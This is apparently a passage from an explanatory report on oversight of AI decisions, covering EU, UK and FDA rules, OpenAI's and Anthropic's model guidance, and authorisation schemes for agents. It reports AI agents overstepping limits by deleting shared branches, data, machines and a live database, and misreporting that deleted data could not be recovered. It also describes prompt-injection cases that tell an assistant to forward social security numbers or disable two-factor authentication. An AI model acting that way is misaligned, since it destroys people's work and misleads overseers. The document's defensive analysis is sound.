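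Article 6(3) exempts a system on this list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must also do one of four jobs. It may perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents, or improve work that a person has already completed. It may detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, so long as it does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review. Or it may perform a preparatory task for an assessment, such as translating an applicant's documents.

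The last of these resembles SCHUFA's defence, but SCHUFA could not use it because a system on the list that profiles people is always high-risk, whatever job it does. For credit scores, the AI Act therefore leads to a similar result to the CJEU's, but that result does not depend on how often a bank follows the scores.

If a system is high-risk, Article 14 requires the provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

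Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop may be enough. But the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warned in its 2025 paper on human oversight of automated decisions that merely having a person present can create a false sense of security.

These duties do not yet apply. The AI Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, but in 2026 the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

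### The FDA: can the doctor check the reasons?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks a different question, because its concern is whether software counts as a medical device. A federal statute excludes some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
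2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

The last criterion comes closest to separating advice from decisions. Suppose a program recommends changing a patient's drug. If it names the two drugs that interact, the patient's test result and the guideline behind the warning, the doctor can check each of them. If it displays only "change drug: 92%", the doctor can accept or reject the recommendation but cannot evaluate the reasoning. The FDA's guidance recommends that software explain in plain language how it reaches its recommendations, what data its developers used and how well they tested it.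 The software should also point out relevant patient information that is missing.

The FDA is also wary of software meant for urgent decisions, which leave little time for review. The FDA used to expect software to offer a list of options, but it relaxed its guidance in January 2026. It now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other criteria. This makes sense, because adding poor options to a list would not help the doctor check the good one.

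The FDA's criterion concerns whether a doctor can review the basis of the advice. Nobody has to show that doctors actually review it, so software that explains its recommendations well can meet the criterion even if a busy doctor accepts all of them.

### One score under four sets of rules

Suppose a bank buys credit scores from an agency, and a clerk makes the final decision on each loan. In one month she handles 1,000 applications, 100 of which score below the recommended cut-off. She departs from the recommendation ten times, so she follows it in 99 percent of cases.

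That figure is not enough to decide whether Article 22 applies. If all ten exceptions were low-scoring applicants to whom she gave loans, she refused 90 percent of low-scoring applicants. If they were all high-scoring applicants whom she refused, she refused every low-scoring applicant. The second pattern fits the CJEU's "in almost all cases" better, although the rate of agreement is the same. If she would have refused the same people without seeing their scores, it is harder to say that the scores determined the outcome.

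The table compares two clerks with this record. The FDA's rules do not cover loans, so the last row is about a hypothetical doctor who treats a medical risk score the same way.

| Rules | Examines each file before agreeing | Follows the score without reading the file |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | The score is a decision if the result still draws strongly on it | The score is a decision, prohibited unless an exception applies |
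| UK | Probably a human decision, so the safeguards for automated decisions do not apply | An automated decision, which requires safeguards |
| EU, AI Act (from December 2027) | High-risk | High-risk |
| US, FDA | Depends on whether the software lets the doctor check its basis | The same |

The clerk's conduct makes the most difference in the UK. It matters less directly under Article 22, where a court considers how far the outcome depended on the score. Under the AI Act and the FDA's criteria, it doesn't affect the classification, which depends on the software's intended use and design. None of these four sets of rules determines who is liable for a wrong decision.

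The careful clerk may still fail the ICO's criteria. She is supposed to understand the system's logic and limitations, but the agency may keep its weights secret from the bank, as SCHUFA kept its weights from OQ. She could spend an hour on each file and still not know why an applicant scored badly. Applying the FDA's independent-review criterion would reveal this problem in a medical product before anyone used it. Under the UK's test, the problem might be discovered only when a refused applicant challenged the bank's claim that a person had made the decision.

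## What are models told about acting and asking, and do they comply?

An approval gate stops only the tool calls that its designer set it to stop. For other calls, the model has to work out from a few words what the user has agreed to. If an engineer types "sort out the disk on the order server", she may want a diagnosis, a list of files or a deletion, and the model may or may not ask her which. AI developers publish documents that describe how they want their models to handle this, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Both companies use these documents in training, but the documents can't block a command as a permission setting can.

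### OpenAI's scope of autonomy

OpenAI added rules about taking action in September 2025, after releasing ChatGPT Agent, which could carry out tasks. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compare the assistant to a consultant who works for a client under an agreed scope of work.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Spec lets the assistant act by itself within a "scope of autonomy" that it and the user both understand, because confirming every step would often be impractical. The scope covers which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as money spent or data used), and when it must pause for clarification or approval.

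OpenAI also wanted a record of each scope in a partly structured form, so that software could enforce it and people could audit it. It suggested five fields. For the full disk, the record might look like this:

| Field | Possible entry for the full disk |
|---|---|
| allowed_tools | File search, file deletion |
| latest_time | 6 a.m. |
| max_cost | $0 |
| tool_constraints | Delete only the forty files on the attached list |
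| additional_details | Stop and call the engineer if any file has changed since she saw the list |

Every scope also had to include a shutdown timer. When it ran out, the assistant had to stop until someone confirmed a new scope. Without a timer, permission the engineer gave during one night's emergency might still apply a month later, when the disk held different files.

The assistant had to stay within the scope even if going beyond it seemed in the user's best interest. If it couldn't finish the job, or if a wider scope would produce much better results, it had to tell the user and ask. Unless an instruction explicitly allowed them, OpenAI prohibited activities such as hacking, deception, acquiring resources and starting sub-agents, which are other AI agents that do part of the work. Sub-agents had to keep to the same scope and obey the same requests to stop.

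A product's design can determine what an assistant may do without asking. In one of OpenAI's examples, a programmer has turned on an "auto-apply code" setting and asks for a fix to a memory leak. The assistant changes the code directly because the setting already permits it.

In another example, the assistant negotiates the scope of a task before starting. A user asks it to plan a business trip to London for 15 to 18 March, with flights from San Francisco, a hotel near Canary Wharf and ground transport, and tells it to book everything through a saved travel account. Although this seems to give full permission, the assistant first replies that it plans to book flights arriving on 15 March and returning on the 18th, three nights in a hotel, and local transport. It says that it is assuming the user prefers non-stop flights, and that it will spend up to $4,000 and finish within 24 hours. It then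 asks for corrections, and whether it should start booking if it finds an itinerary that fits.

The user never mentioned money, so the $4,000 limit is the assistant's guess, and the user sees it before the assistant spends anything. The dates were ambiguous too. Flights from San Francisco to London usually land the next day, so a traveller who wants to arrive on the 15th has to leave on the 14th. A user who meant to leave on the 15th can correct the date in a few words now, but may have to pay to change the tickets later.

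Once the user agrees, the assistant can make all the bookings without asking again. The user decided on the scope but not on any particular hotel or flight, so the assistant makes each booking as an autonomous decision system within limits. Asking about each taxi would put the user back in the loop, but OpenAI warns that when the scope is very narrow, people who have to confirm trivial actions may get used to confirming everything, including actions they should refuse.

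### Side effects inside the scope

Permission to do a job does not make every way of doing it acceptable. OpenAI's 2025 list of side effects includes:

- spending money;
- sending emails;
- deleting files on the user's computer;
- changing external documents;
- making a tool request that contains sensitive data;
- expanding permissions to systems or data;
- delegating to a sub-agent;
- generating text at all, since this uses some of the user's time and money.

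Some of these may be what the user asked for, so "side effect" is an odd name for them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about a rule that the model should treat side effects as real, arguing that direct effects must count too.

Within the scope, the assistant should keep side effects small and in proportion to the job. It should prefer actions it can reverse itself over ones the user would have to reverse. For example, moving the forty backups to a holding folder is better than deleting them and relying on the engineer to request copies from a storage supplier. Before an irreversible step, OpenAI suggests a backup or a dry run, which shows what a command would do without doing it. The assistant should also record what it has done and how to undo it, because a crash or an order to stop could leave the job half finished.

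These rules can require the assistant to ask a question even when the user has specified how to do the task. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete "old promotional emails from the last 6 months". In the approved response, the assistant offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the promotional emails so that the user can recover them. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the assistant starts deleting immediately.

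Archiving the emails departs from the user's request to delete them, but it is safer because the user has not seen which messages the assistant would class as promotional, and a shop's email might contain a receipt or a ticket. The request is also unclear, because "old" emails "from the last 6 months" could be a slip for emails older than six months. The assistant only proposes archiving, so the user can still choose deletion.

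### What the October 2026 revision changed

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The part on faithfulness now contains the chain of command, which sets which instructions override others. Rules at the "root" level come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Instructions from OpenAI's system messages come next, followed by those from developers who build products on the model, and then those from users. Even hints from the context can override guidelines, the weakest level.

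The revision moved the section on side effects from the root level to the user level, so a user can now explicitly override it, and under the chain of command so can a developer. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but cites an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. This is plausible for most requests, since a user could always widen the scope. The move may matter more when someone in a hurry types "just do it and don't ask me anything". The assistant previously had to minimise side effects within whatever scope that instruction set, but now it might treat the instruction as permission not to.

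A related rule, still at the root level, requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly says otherwise, even when a task looks like a test. A note added in this version tells it not to get around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly. For example, if the engineer forbids the assistant to delete files, it may not ask a sub-agent to delete them.

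Other new passages deal with guesses about the user. The model may point out that someone could regret sending an angry email and help them reconsider, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. This matters more when a model has memory, because it can use a user's past requests to make many more predictions. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and should not turn a request made in one situation into a standing preference. An inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level.

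KIberblick also describes an example in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks before paying one whose bank details have changed. The user gave standing permission to pay bills, but probably had the usual payees and accounts in mind. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new examples several reasons support the same answer, so they teach the model little about difficult cases. This example arguably has that weakness, since changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud and a mistaken payment may be hard to recover. A bill from the same supplier, with the same bank details but 30 percent higher than usual, would be a more useful test.

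In its note on the revision, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, OpenAI mentions revised guidance on side effects but not the scope record or the shutdown timer. A short release note can leave out rules that are still in force, so this omission doesn't show that OpenAI dropped either one. The five fields and the timer are best read as requirements of the 2025 version.

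### Written limits and good judgment

OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that its models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Anthropic had already made judgment central to its approach. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), it says it generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgment, although it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. Anthropic accepts that rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate, but argues that they cannot anticipate every situation and can lead to bad results when followed rigidly.

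Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. If the engineer would rather delete old backups than pay for a larger disk, Claude can explain why it disagrees, but the choice is hers. The constitution also warns against needless check-ins, because waiting for a person can slow a long task considerably. Claude should look for ways to ask a question while it continues other work, or to make its choices clear and easy to reverse. It should be especially careful with destructive actions. Pausing for confirmation is generally most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action.

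A written scope and Claude's constitution can lead to different actions when something unexpected happens. Suppose the engineer has allowed the assistant to delete forty named files and do nothing else, and has gone to bed. The deletion frees too little space, but the assistant finds a large folder of logs that it could safely compress. Compressing them is outside the scope, so under OpenAI's 2025 rules the assistant must ask, and if the engineer doesn't wake up, the database stops. Claude's constitution gives the assistant more room to compress the logs and leave her a message, because compression is easy to reverse.

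Suppose one of the forty files changed ten minutes ago, so a program may still be using it. The file is on the approved list, so a simple limit would allow the model to delete it. A model with good judgment would leave the file alone and ask about it, but one with poor judgment might even delete a forty-first file that the engineer hadn't listed, because it seemed obviously useless.

People can check afterwards whether an assistant stayed within a written scope. If the limit was $4,000 and the assistant spent $4,600, a reviewer can see that it broke the limit without judging whether the extra spending was sensible. Ordinary software can also block a payment that would exceed the limit, even if the model has misread the request. Nobody can enforce "use good judgment" in the same way, though some developers have a second model check proposed actions.

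Mowshowitz thinks the contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character has, if anything, widened. The two companies seem closer on when a model should act and when it should ask. Both expect the model to consider what the user means as well as the literal words, to prefer reversible steps, and to take special care before destructive ones. The 2025 Spec also relied on judgment at many important points. A field in a record can't define when an action is "proportionate", and OpenAI told the assistant to make reasonable assumptions when the right trade-off was unclear. For an action that would be costly and permanent, a written limit that leaves room for judgment seems better than a limit or judgment alone, because each prevents different mistakes.

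### Overreach and honest mistakes

OpenAI said in its 2025 Spec that its models did not yet fully reflect the document. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company said the same of the revised version. *SpecEval* (2025), which looks at developers' specifications more generally, says that "significant gaps remain" between what the companies promise and what their models do. OpenAI has since published its own tests, which Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, say measure how well models follow the Spec. Because the Spec also covers matters such as honesty, personality and sensitive topics, a model could score well overall and still delete things without asking.

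*Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic's article about its programming assistant, describes cases from the company's own offices that show what can go wrong. One user asked the assistant to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code, and programmers usually keep some branches on their own computers and others on a shared server. The assistant listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

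Another user asked an assistant to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a group of shared computers. The assistant found several jobs with similar names, chose one and sent the command to cancel it without confirmation that it was the user's.

Anthropic distinguishes overreach from honest mistakes about what an action will affect. When a model overreaches, it understands the user's goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve. In an honest mistake, it has the facts wrong, for example by thinking that a shared resource exists only for testing. The same command could result from either. If the assistant knew that colleagues were using the branches but assumed that "clean up" covered them, it overreached. If it believed that nobody else could be affected, it made an honest mistake.

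In the job case, choosing somebody else's job would be a factual error, but the assistant also acted on a guess when it could have shown the user the candidates. These problems need different remedies. Labelling each job with its owner's name would prevent many mistakes, but it would not stop a model that treats a useful goal as justification for cancelling a colleague's job. A stricter instruction might stop that model, but it would do little for one that has misidentified the job as the user's.

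OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, the safety report on a model it released in July 2026, describes the model destructively cleaning up machines that the user had not named. Naming the machines to clean ordinarily implies that the others are off limits, so this looks more like overreach than the branches case does. It could still have begun with a mistake, such as the model believing that the other machines were copies of the named ones. In October 2026, OpenAI also disclosed that some agents had read routine instructions as giving wider permission than anyone had meant.

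Incident reports prove that models overreach, but not how often, because they rarely include the number of tasks that went well. Even a low rate matters. If an assistant overreached in one task in a thousand, a company that gave it 2,000 tasks a day would see about two cases a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the assistant has access to, since the harm can range from the nuisance of unwanted drafts to deleted databases that could close the company.

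It is difficult to measure how often assistants take unauthorised actions, because someone has to decide what the user authorised. Two graders might disagree about whether "clean up old branches" includes the shared server. The rate also depends on the choice of tasks. Everyday work offers few opportunities to overreach, while a test full of locked files and tempting shortcuts offers many, so the two rates can't be compared directly. A test that counts only unauthorised actions would give a perfect score to an assistant that asks permission for everything, so a fair test would also count needless questions.

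### Why a goal does not authorise every means

People delegate by stating goals because listing every permitted step would take longer than doing the job. If an engineer asked an assistant to "free up some space", compressing logs and removing another team's files would both satisfy the request. She would probably approve only the first, but she would not have thought to forbid the second.

OpenAI's 2025 Spec says that the assistant should never pursue goals "in ways that aren't directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions". If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the assistant can suggest what to say, but it must not message the colleague to settle the matter. Taken literally, this standard would rule out most useful work, since "Book a trip to London" doesn't logically dictate any particular flight. OpenAI tells the assistant to fill such gaps by assuming that users have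 roughly the preferences of an average, reasonable person. This works for choosing non-stop flights, which most people like, but is little help in choosing which backups to delete, because that depends on the particular company and files.

Predicting that a user would agree to an action is not the same as having permission, and the chance that every prediction is right falls as the number of predictions grows. Suppose the assistant is 99 percent sure, for each of forty files, that the engineer would agree to its deletion. If the chances are independent, the probability that she would agree to all forty is 0.99^40, or about 67 percent, which leaves roughly a one in three chance that she would have kept at least one. Deleting the whole list without showing it to her could therefore be wrong even if the assistant's confidence about each file is justified.

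Even the text of a user's message may not express what the user wants. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for an email that summarises it. The article ends with an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The user almost certainly didn't read that instruction. The approved response is to write the summary, mention the strange instruction, and forward nothing unless the user asks again.

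In a related example, a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company web page. Someone has altered the instructions to include turning off two-factor authentication, the extra check that protects an account when a password leaks. The user authorised the assistant to follow the page, but assumed the IT department had written what was on it. OpenAI wants the assistant to report the suspicious instructions and ask before changing anything.

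Even when a model knows exactly what the user wants, it may still lack permission to act, because people can consent only to things that are theirs to decide. The user who asked for a clean-up might have wanted every old branch deleted, including those on the shared server. But some of those branches may have held unfinished work by colleagues who had not agreed to its deletion. Asking the user "are you sure?" would have confirmed the request without showing that the user had the right to delete the colleagues' work.

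## How does a system establish who authorised an action?

A model can't determine from a typed request whether the user has the right to delete a colleague's work. Other software can check this if it can identify the user. *Authentication* establishes who someone is, for example with a password or a fingerprint. *Authorisation* establishes what that person may do, and *attribution* establishes afterwards who did what, usually from a log. All three are easy when the engineer logs in to the order server and deletes a backup herself. The server identifies her from her login, her account has permission to delete backups, and her name appears in the log beside the deletion.

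An assistant makes it harder to establish who authorised an action. A service now has to authenticate both the assistant's software and the user, and to record which permissions the user meant to give, according to South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper published in October 2025 by the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards. Clicking a button clearly grants permission, but a user may instruct an assistant with a forwarded email or a scanned invoice, and the assistant has to work out what that permits. Many systems also log an assistant's action exactly as if the user had performed it, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which of them acted.

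"Authorised" can also mean either that someone had permission to do something or that they decided to do it. The engineer's account may have permission to delete every backup on the server, but that doesn't mean she decided to delete these forty. A system needs evidence of both the permission and the decision.

### Three ways to give an assistant access

Suppose the assistant deletes a backup called orders-0304. The log entry and the engineer's access through the assistant both depend on whose credentials the assistant used.

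| Set-up | Log entry | What the user can reach through the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own login | "engineer deleted orders-0304" | Whatever her account can reach |
| A limited token issued on her behalf | "assistant 12, for engineer, deleted orders-0304" | Only what she may do herself and has also granted to the assistant |
| The assistant's own service identity | "ops-assistant deleted orders-0304" | Whatever the service can reach, unless other software checks her rights |

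The quickest option to set up is for the assistant to use the engineer's own login. She gives it her password, or runs it on her own computer under her own account. An assistant that clicks and types in her browser has much the same effect, since a website can hardly distinguish its actions from hers. *Back to the Future* (2026), an article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that this undermines *non-repudiation*, the assurance that people cannot credibly deny what they did. If the engineer says that the assistant deleted the file without asking her, the log can't show whether she is telling the truth.

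An assistant that uses a user's login starts with only that user's permissions, but it may find a way to get more. NIST notes that agents can come across forgotten credentials and use them to gain wider access. For example, an assistant trying to free disk space might find an administrator's key in an old configuration file and use it to delete files that the user's account could not.

Combining data can also reveal something she should not know, whichever set-up the company uses. She may be allowed to open the travel bookings, the meeting calendar and the office leases, but a summary of all three might reveal that the company plans to close a site. Checking her access to each file separately would not settle whether she may see the summary. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an organisation should decide such cases in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity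 and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper.

A token is data that software presents with each request in place of a password. Many services issue tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets, for example, a calendar application read a user's airline bookings without learning the airline password. An engineer could log in to an authorisation server and agree that an assistant may delete files in the backup folder until six o'clock. The server would issue a token with those limits, and the storage system would check it before deleting anything. When a user grants an assistant some of their own access rights in this way, it is called *delegation*.

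*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth with three linked tokens. One identifies the user, as in an ordinary login. Another identifies the assistant and can describe its abilities and limitations. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and contains the limits on the assistant's powers and an expiry date. A service can then verify which person gave which powers to which assistant. The OpenID Foundation's white paper describes a simpler version, in which a single access token names both the user and the agent.

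If *U* is the set of actions the engineer may perform and *D* the set she has delegated, the assistant should be able to perform only the actions in both sets, *U* ∩ *D*, because she can't give the assistant a right she doesn't have. Enforcing this limit correctly requires the service to have current information about *U*. If her manager removes her access at noon, a token issued that morning may keep working until it expires.

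The set *D* has to be precise enough for software to enforce. An instruction such as "don't touch sensitive data" leaves too much to interpretation, so South and colleagues recommend formal rules about resources, such as which folders the assistant may change. The user can state the limit in ordinary words, then check the rule a model produces from them before it takes effect. A rule that confines the assistant to the backup folder remains in force even if an attacker tricks the model, but it won't stop the assistant from deleting the wrong backup there.

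An ordinary token works for whoever holds it, so if a thief copied one, the log would record the thief's deletions as the assistant's. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. NIST favours short-lived tokens with narrow limits, and points to methods that also make the holder prove they have a secret key.

A service identity belongs to the assistant itself and not to any user. It suits work done with nobody present, such as monitoring disks overnight, and jobs that last for weeks, such as setting up a new employee's accounts. It becomes risky when the assistant takes requests from people with fewer rights than it has. Suppose the assistant may read every folder in the company, and an intern asks it to summarise the salary files. The storage system supplies the files because the assistant's account is entitled to them. Security engineers call this the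 *confused deputy* problem, in which a program uses its own wide rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. To prevent it, other software has to check the intern's rights before each request. South's white paper recommends keeping an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who will receive its output.

Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a hurried team connecting a purchasing assistant to an existing service account with broad rights. Two weeks later, auditors find that the assistant has awarded contracts without competition and changed suppliers' bank details. They have only chat records, fragments of prompts and tool logs to explain why, and nobody has been named as responsible for the assistant. The difficulty in this hypothetical case is realistic. A log could correctly attribute every order to the service account without helping auditors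 find out who, if anyone, had asked for it.

### When an assistant delegates to other agents

Suppose the assistant uses one sub-agent to search for old backups and another to delete them. The search agent needs only to read the disk, and the deletion agent needs only to delete forty files. Each agent should therefore receive a subset of the rights of the agent that called it, a practice known as *scope attenuation*. The storage system must also verify the whole chain back to the engineer. If it receives only the last agent's name, the log will list the deletion under a program that she may never have heard of.

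An agent can narrow the rights it passes on in two main ways. It can ask a central server for a more limited token each time it delegates, which takes longer but makes access easier to withdraw. Some token formats also let an agent make a more restricted copy without contacting anyone. This is faster, but if the engineer changes her mind, copies that agents have already passed on may continue to work. South calls withdrawing permission in such systems a "largely unsolved" problem.

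A partial answer is to limit both how long a token lasts and how many times an agent can use it. A sub-agent that deletes ten files a second could delete 3,000 with a token that lasts five minutes, but no more than forty if the token is also limited to forty deletions.

### Approving one exact action

Even a perfect token shows only that the assistant was allowed to delete files in the backup folder. To show that the engineer chose these forty, the system must tie her approval to one exact action. *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, describes how to do this. For the full disk, the sequence would be:

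1. The assistant prepares a record of the proposed deletion without carrying it out. The record lists the server, the forty files and any conditions that must hold, such as that no program is using them.
2. Ordinary software calculates a *digest* of the record, a short code that changes if the record changes.
3. The system shows the engineer the full record, since a summary by the assistant might leave something out.
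4. The system verifies her identity and her right to delete the files. It stores her approval with the digest, an expiry time and a random number that prevents anyone from using the approval twice.
5. Just before the deletion, the software recalculates the digest and checks the conditions again. If anything has changed, it stops and prepares a new record for her to approve.
6. The software deletes the forty files and nothing else.
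7. It issues a receipt that identifies the approver, lists what it rechecked and describes what it found on the disk afterwards.

Adding a forty-first file changes the digest, so this approval can't extend to that file, as approval of a rule could. In the slides' example, the approval also expires after fifteen minutes.

A digest protects only what is in the record. If the record contains just the names of the files, the digest stays the same when someone overwrites one of them, so the record should also include a digest of each file's contents. A file could still change between the last check and the deletion, unless the storage system locks it before that check.

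One engineer's approval might not be enough to delete data. The slides put deletion in their most serious category, which requires either two people or a "break-glass" procedure, an emergency override with stronger identity checks, fuller logging and a review afterwards. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, is less strict and lets the company decide in its risk policy whether a deletion needs one reviewer or several. Under both, the system would normally block the action if nobody answers, so the company also needs a second person to call.

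The receipt should be based on a check of the disk, because an assistant's own account of what it did may be wrong. The slides cite an incident from July 2025 in which a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, erased a live database despite repeated instructions to freeze the code. The agent then reported that the data could not be recovered, but restoring it worked. A user who believed this report might have given up on recoverable data.

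### Fresh identity checks and signed payments

If the engineer logged in at nine in the morning, an approval at two the next morning shows only that someone used her open session. For serious actions, a system can require her fingerprint or security key again when she approves. A standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication sends the request to a separate device, such as her phone, with a message describing the action. The assistant can do other work while it waits. A separate device is especially useful when the assistant can operate her computer, because the assistant might otherwise be able to click "approve" itself.

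People can approve requests on a phone out of habit. NIST compares the problem to an attack in which someone who has stolen a password sends login requests until the owner accepts one without thinking. NIST also warns that an assistant may ask for a password in the conversation, which would let it impersonate the user. Sending the user to a trusted web page is safer because the password never passes through the assistant.

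Payments need a record that a shop or bank can also check. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's instructions as signed *mandates*. A digital signature is a code made with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. Suppose the engineer decides to rent a larger disk and keep the backups. She signs an Intent Mandate that allows the assistant to spend up to $50 a month. The assistant finds a suitable disk for $38, and she approves the offer by signing a Cart Mandate. If the supplier then charges $58, she can use the mandates to show that she agreed to pay $38 and set a limit of $50.

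If the user authorised a task in advance, the agent can generate the Cart Mandate itself, without the user seeing the purchase, as long as the offer exactly meets the conditions of the Intent Mandate. An auditor therefore needs to know whether a person approved the specific purchase, and the same applies to any standing approval. AWS points out that standing approvals move human judgment to the time of the grant, and advises limiting each one to a specific command or resource. For each action taken under one, the log should cite the grant and its date, so that nobody mistakes the action for a new human decision.

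### Standards work in 2025 and 2026

South's white paper concludes that existing standards work well for one assistant that uses several tools within a single organisation, where one login system covers everything. They work less well when a job continues after the user has left or crosses into another organisation with its own logins and rules.

In a February 2026 concept paper, NIST asked how to bind an agent's identity to a person's when that person approves its actions, and how to make logs that nobody can secretly alter. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). Two industry coalitions, whose comments Kotz summarises, asked for records that clearly separate what a person intended from what an agent did. NIST plans a demonstration and a practical guide, but the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent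 Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is short for "super intelligence"), was still inviting comments in November.

Proposals are multiplying at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) distinguishes two independent proposals that are both called AAuth. One would extend OAuth, while the other has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, so a company buying an assistant "with AAuth support" would need to ask which one it supports. Until products adopt common standards, a chain of approval that one company can verify may be unreadable to another company's software.

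### What the record proves

A record of the full sequence can prove that the engineer's account approved the deletion of those forty files at 2:14 a.m., and that the list had not changed by the time the software acted. This would settle many disputes, such as whether the assistant added a file after she approved the list. The company has to keep the record where neither she nor the assistant can alter it, or it would prove much less.

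A signature by itself proves only that someone, or some program, used an engineer's key. A colleague might have used her unlocked laptop, or an attacker might have taken over her session. A fresh fingerprint check makes both less likely.

Shared accounts weaken the evidence further. If four engineers log in as "night-shift", the log narrows the approver down to four people at best, and the company has to work out which one it was from rotas and memory. Tokens and digests don't help, because every approval still carries the same shared name. Each engineer needs her own account, which can have the night shift's permissions while she is on duty.

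More detailed records also reveal more about the people in them. Flanagan's *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) asks what identifying agents means for the people they act for. A log that links every tool call to the engineer would help after an accident, but her employer could also use it to examine everything she asked the assistant during a night shift. The company can sometimes disclose less to outsiders. A disk supplier may need proof that an authorised employee approved an order, but it doesn't need her name. South's white paper describes cryptographic methods for proving the authorisation without revealing the name, though fitting them into existing standards remains difficult.

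A record of approval is weak evidence that the reviewer understood what she approved. AWS recommends logging both when a reviewer receives a request and when she answers it. If a reviewer approved forty files three seconds after the request arrived, she almost certainly didn't read the list. If she took ten minutes, she may have studied the list carefully or been doing something else, so a long delay doesn't confirm a careful review.

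An approval also doesn't show that the engineer was free to refuse. If her manager had told her to accept whatever the assistant recommended, the log would look the same. To find out, an investigator would have to ask how often engineers had rejected the assistant's recommendations, and what happened to those who did. The answers may matter more than anything in the log to whether she is morally or legally responsible.

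## Is it fair to hold the approving user responsible?

Suppose one of the forty deleted backups, orders-0304, was the only copy of a day's orders. The log shows that the engineer's account approved the deletion, and she agrees she clicked the button. Her company has to decide whether to blame her.

The case for blaming her is fairly strong. She chose the goal, and in many workplaces she would also have chosen the assistant and how much it could do without asking. She knows things the assistant may not, for instance that the accountants will need those orders in April. She could also have refused. If she isn't responsible for what she approves, it is hard to see why the company asks for her approval.

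She can also give her reasons, apologise to the accountants, help rebuild the records and act differently next time. An assistant can produce an explanation and an apology in seconds, but it has no job or money to lose. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) criticises how operators get blamed for accidents, but still accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in the same way.

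Some users blame themselves. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code when it began erasing the live site, including years of course data. A small setup mistake on a new laptop had led the tool to treat the real system as a duplicate. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS, and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it make and carry out the changes from start to finish. He seems right to accept some responsibility, even though he neither wanted nor foresaw the loss. Claude Code has settings that make it ask first, and he had removed the checks that could have prevented the deletion.

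### What the argument requires

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gives two conditions for holding someone responsible. The person must know the particular facts surrounding the action, and must be able to decide freely among suitable alternatives. Someone approving an assistant's proposal can meet these conditions only if she has time to learn the facts, the competence to understand them, and enough authority to make refusal a real option.

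The deletion could happen in either of two ways. In the first, the assistant asks the engineer for approval at two in the afternoon, describes what each file contains and warns that orders-0304 has no other copy. The disk will not fill up until the next morning. In the second, it is four in the morning, and the engineer is eleven hours into her shift and has answered sixty prompts since midnight. The next prompt reads "Routine clean-up ready. Proceed?" She approves in both cases, and the company loses orders-0304.

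| Condition | Clear warning, ample time | Vague prompt, long shift |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | She knows the file is the only copy | She doesn't know which files will go |
| Control | She can keep that file or rent a larger disk | She can only accept or refuse the whole clean-up |
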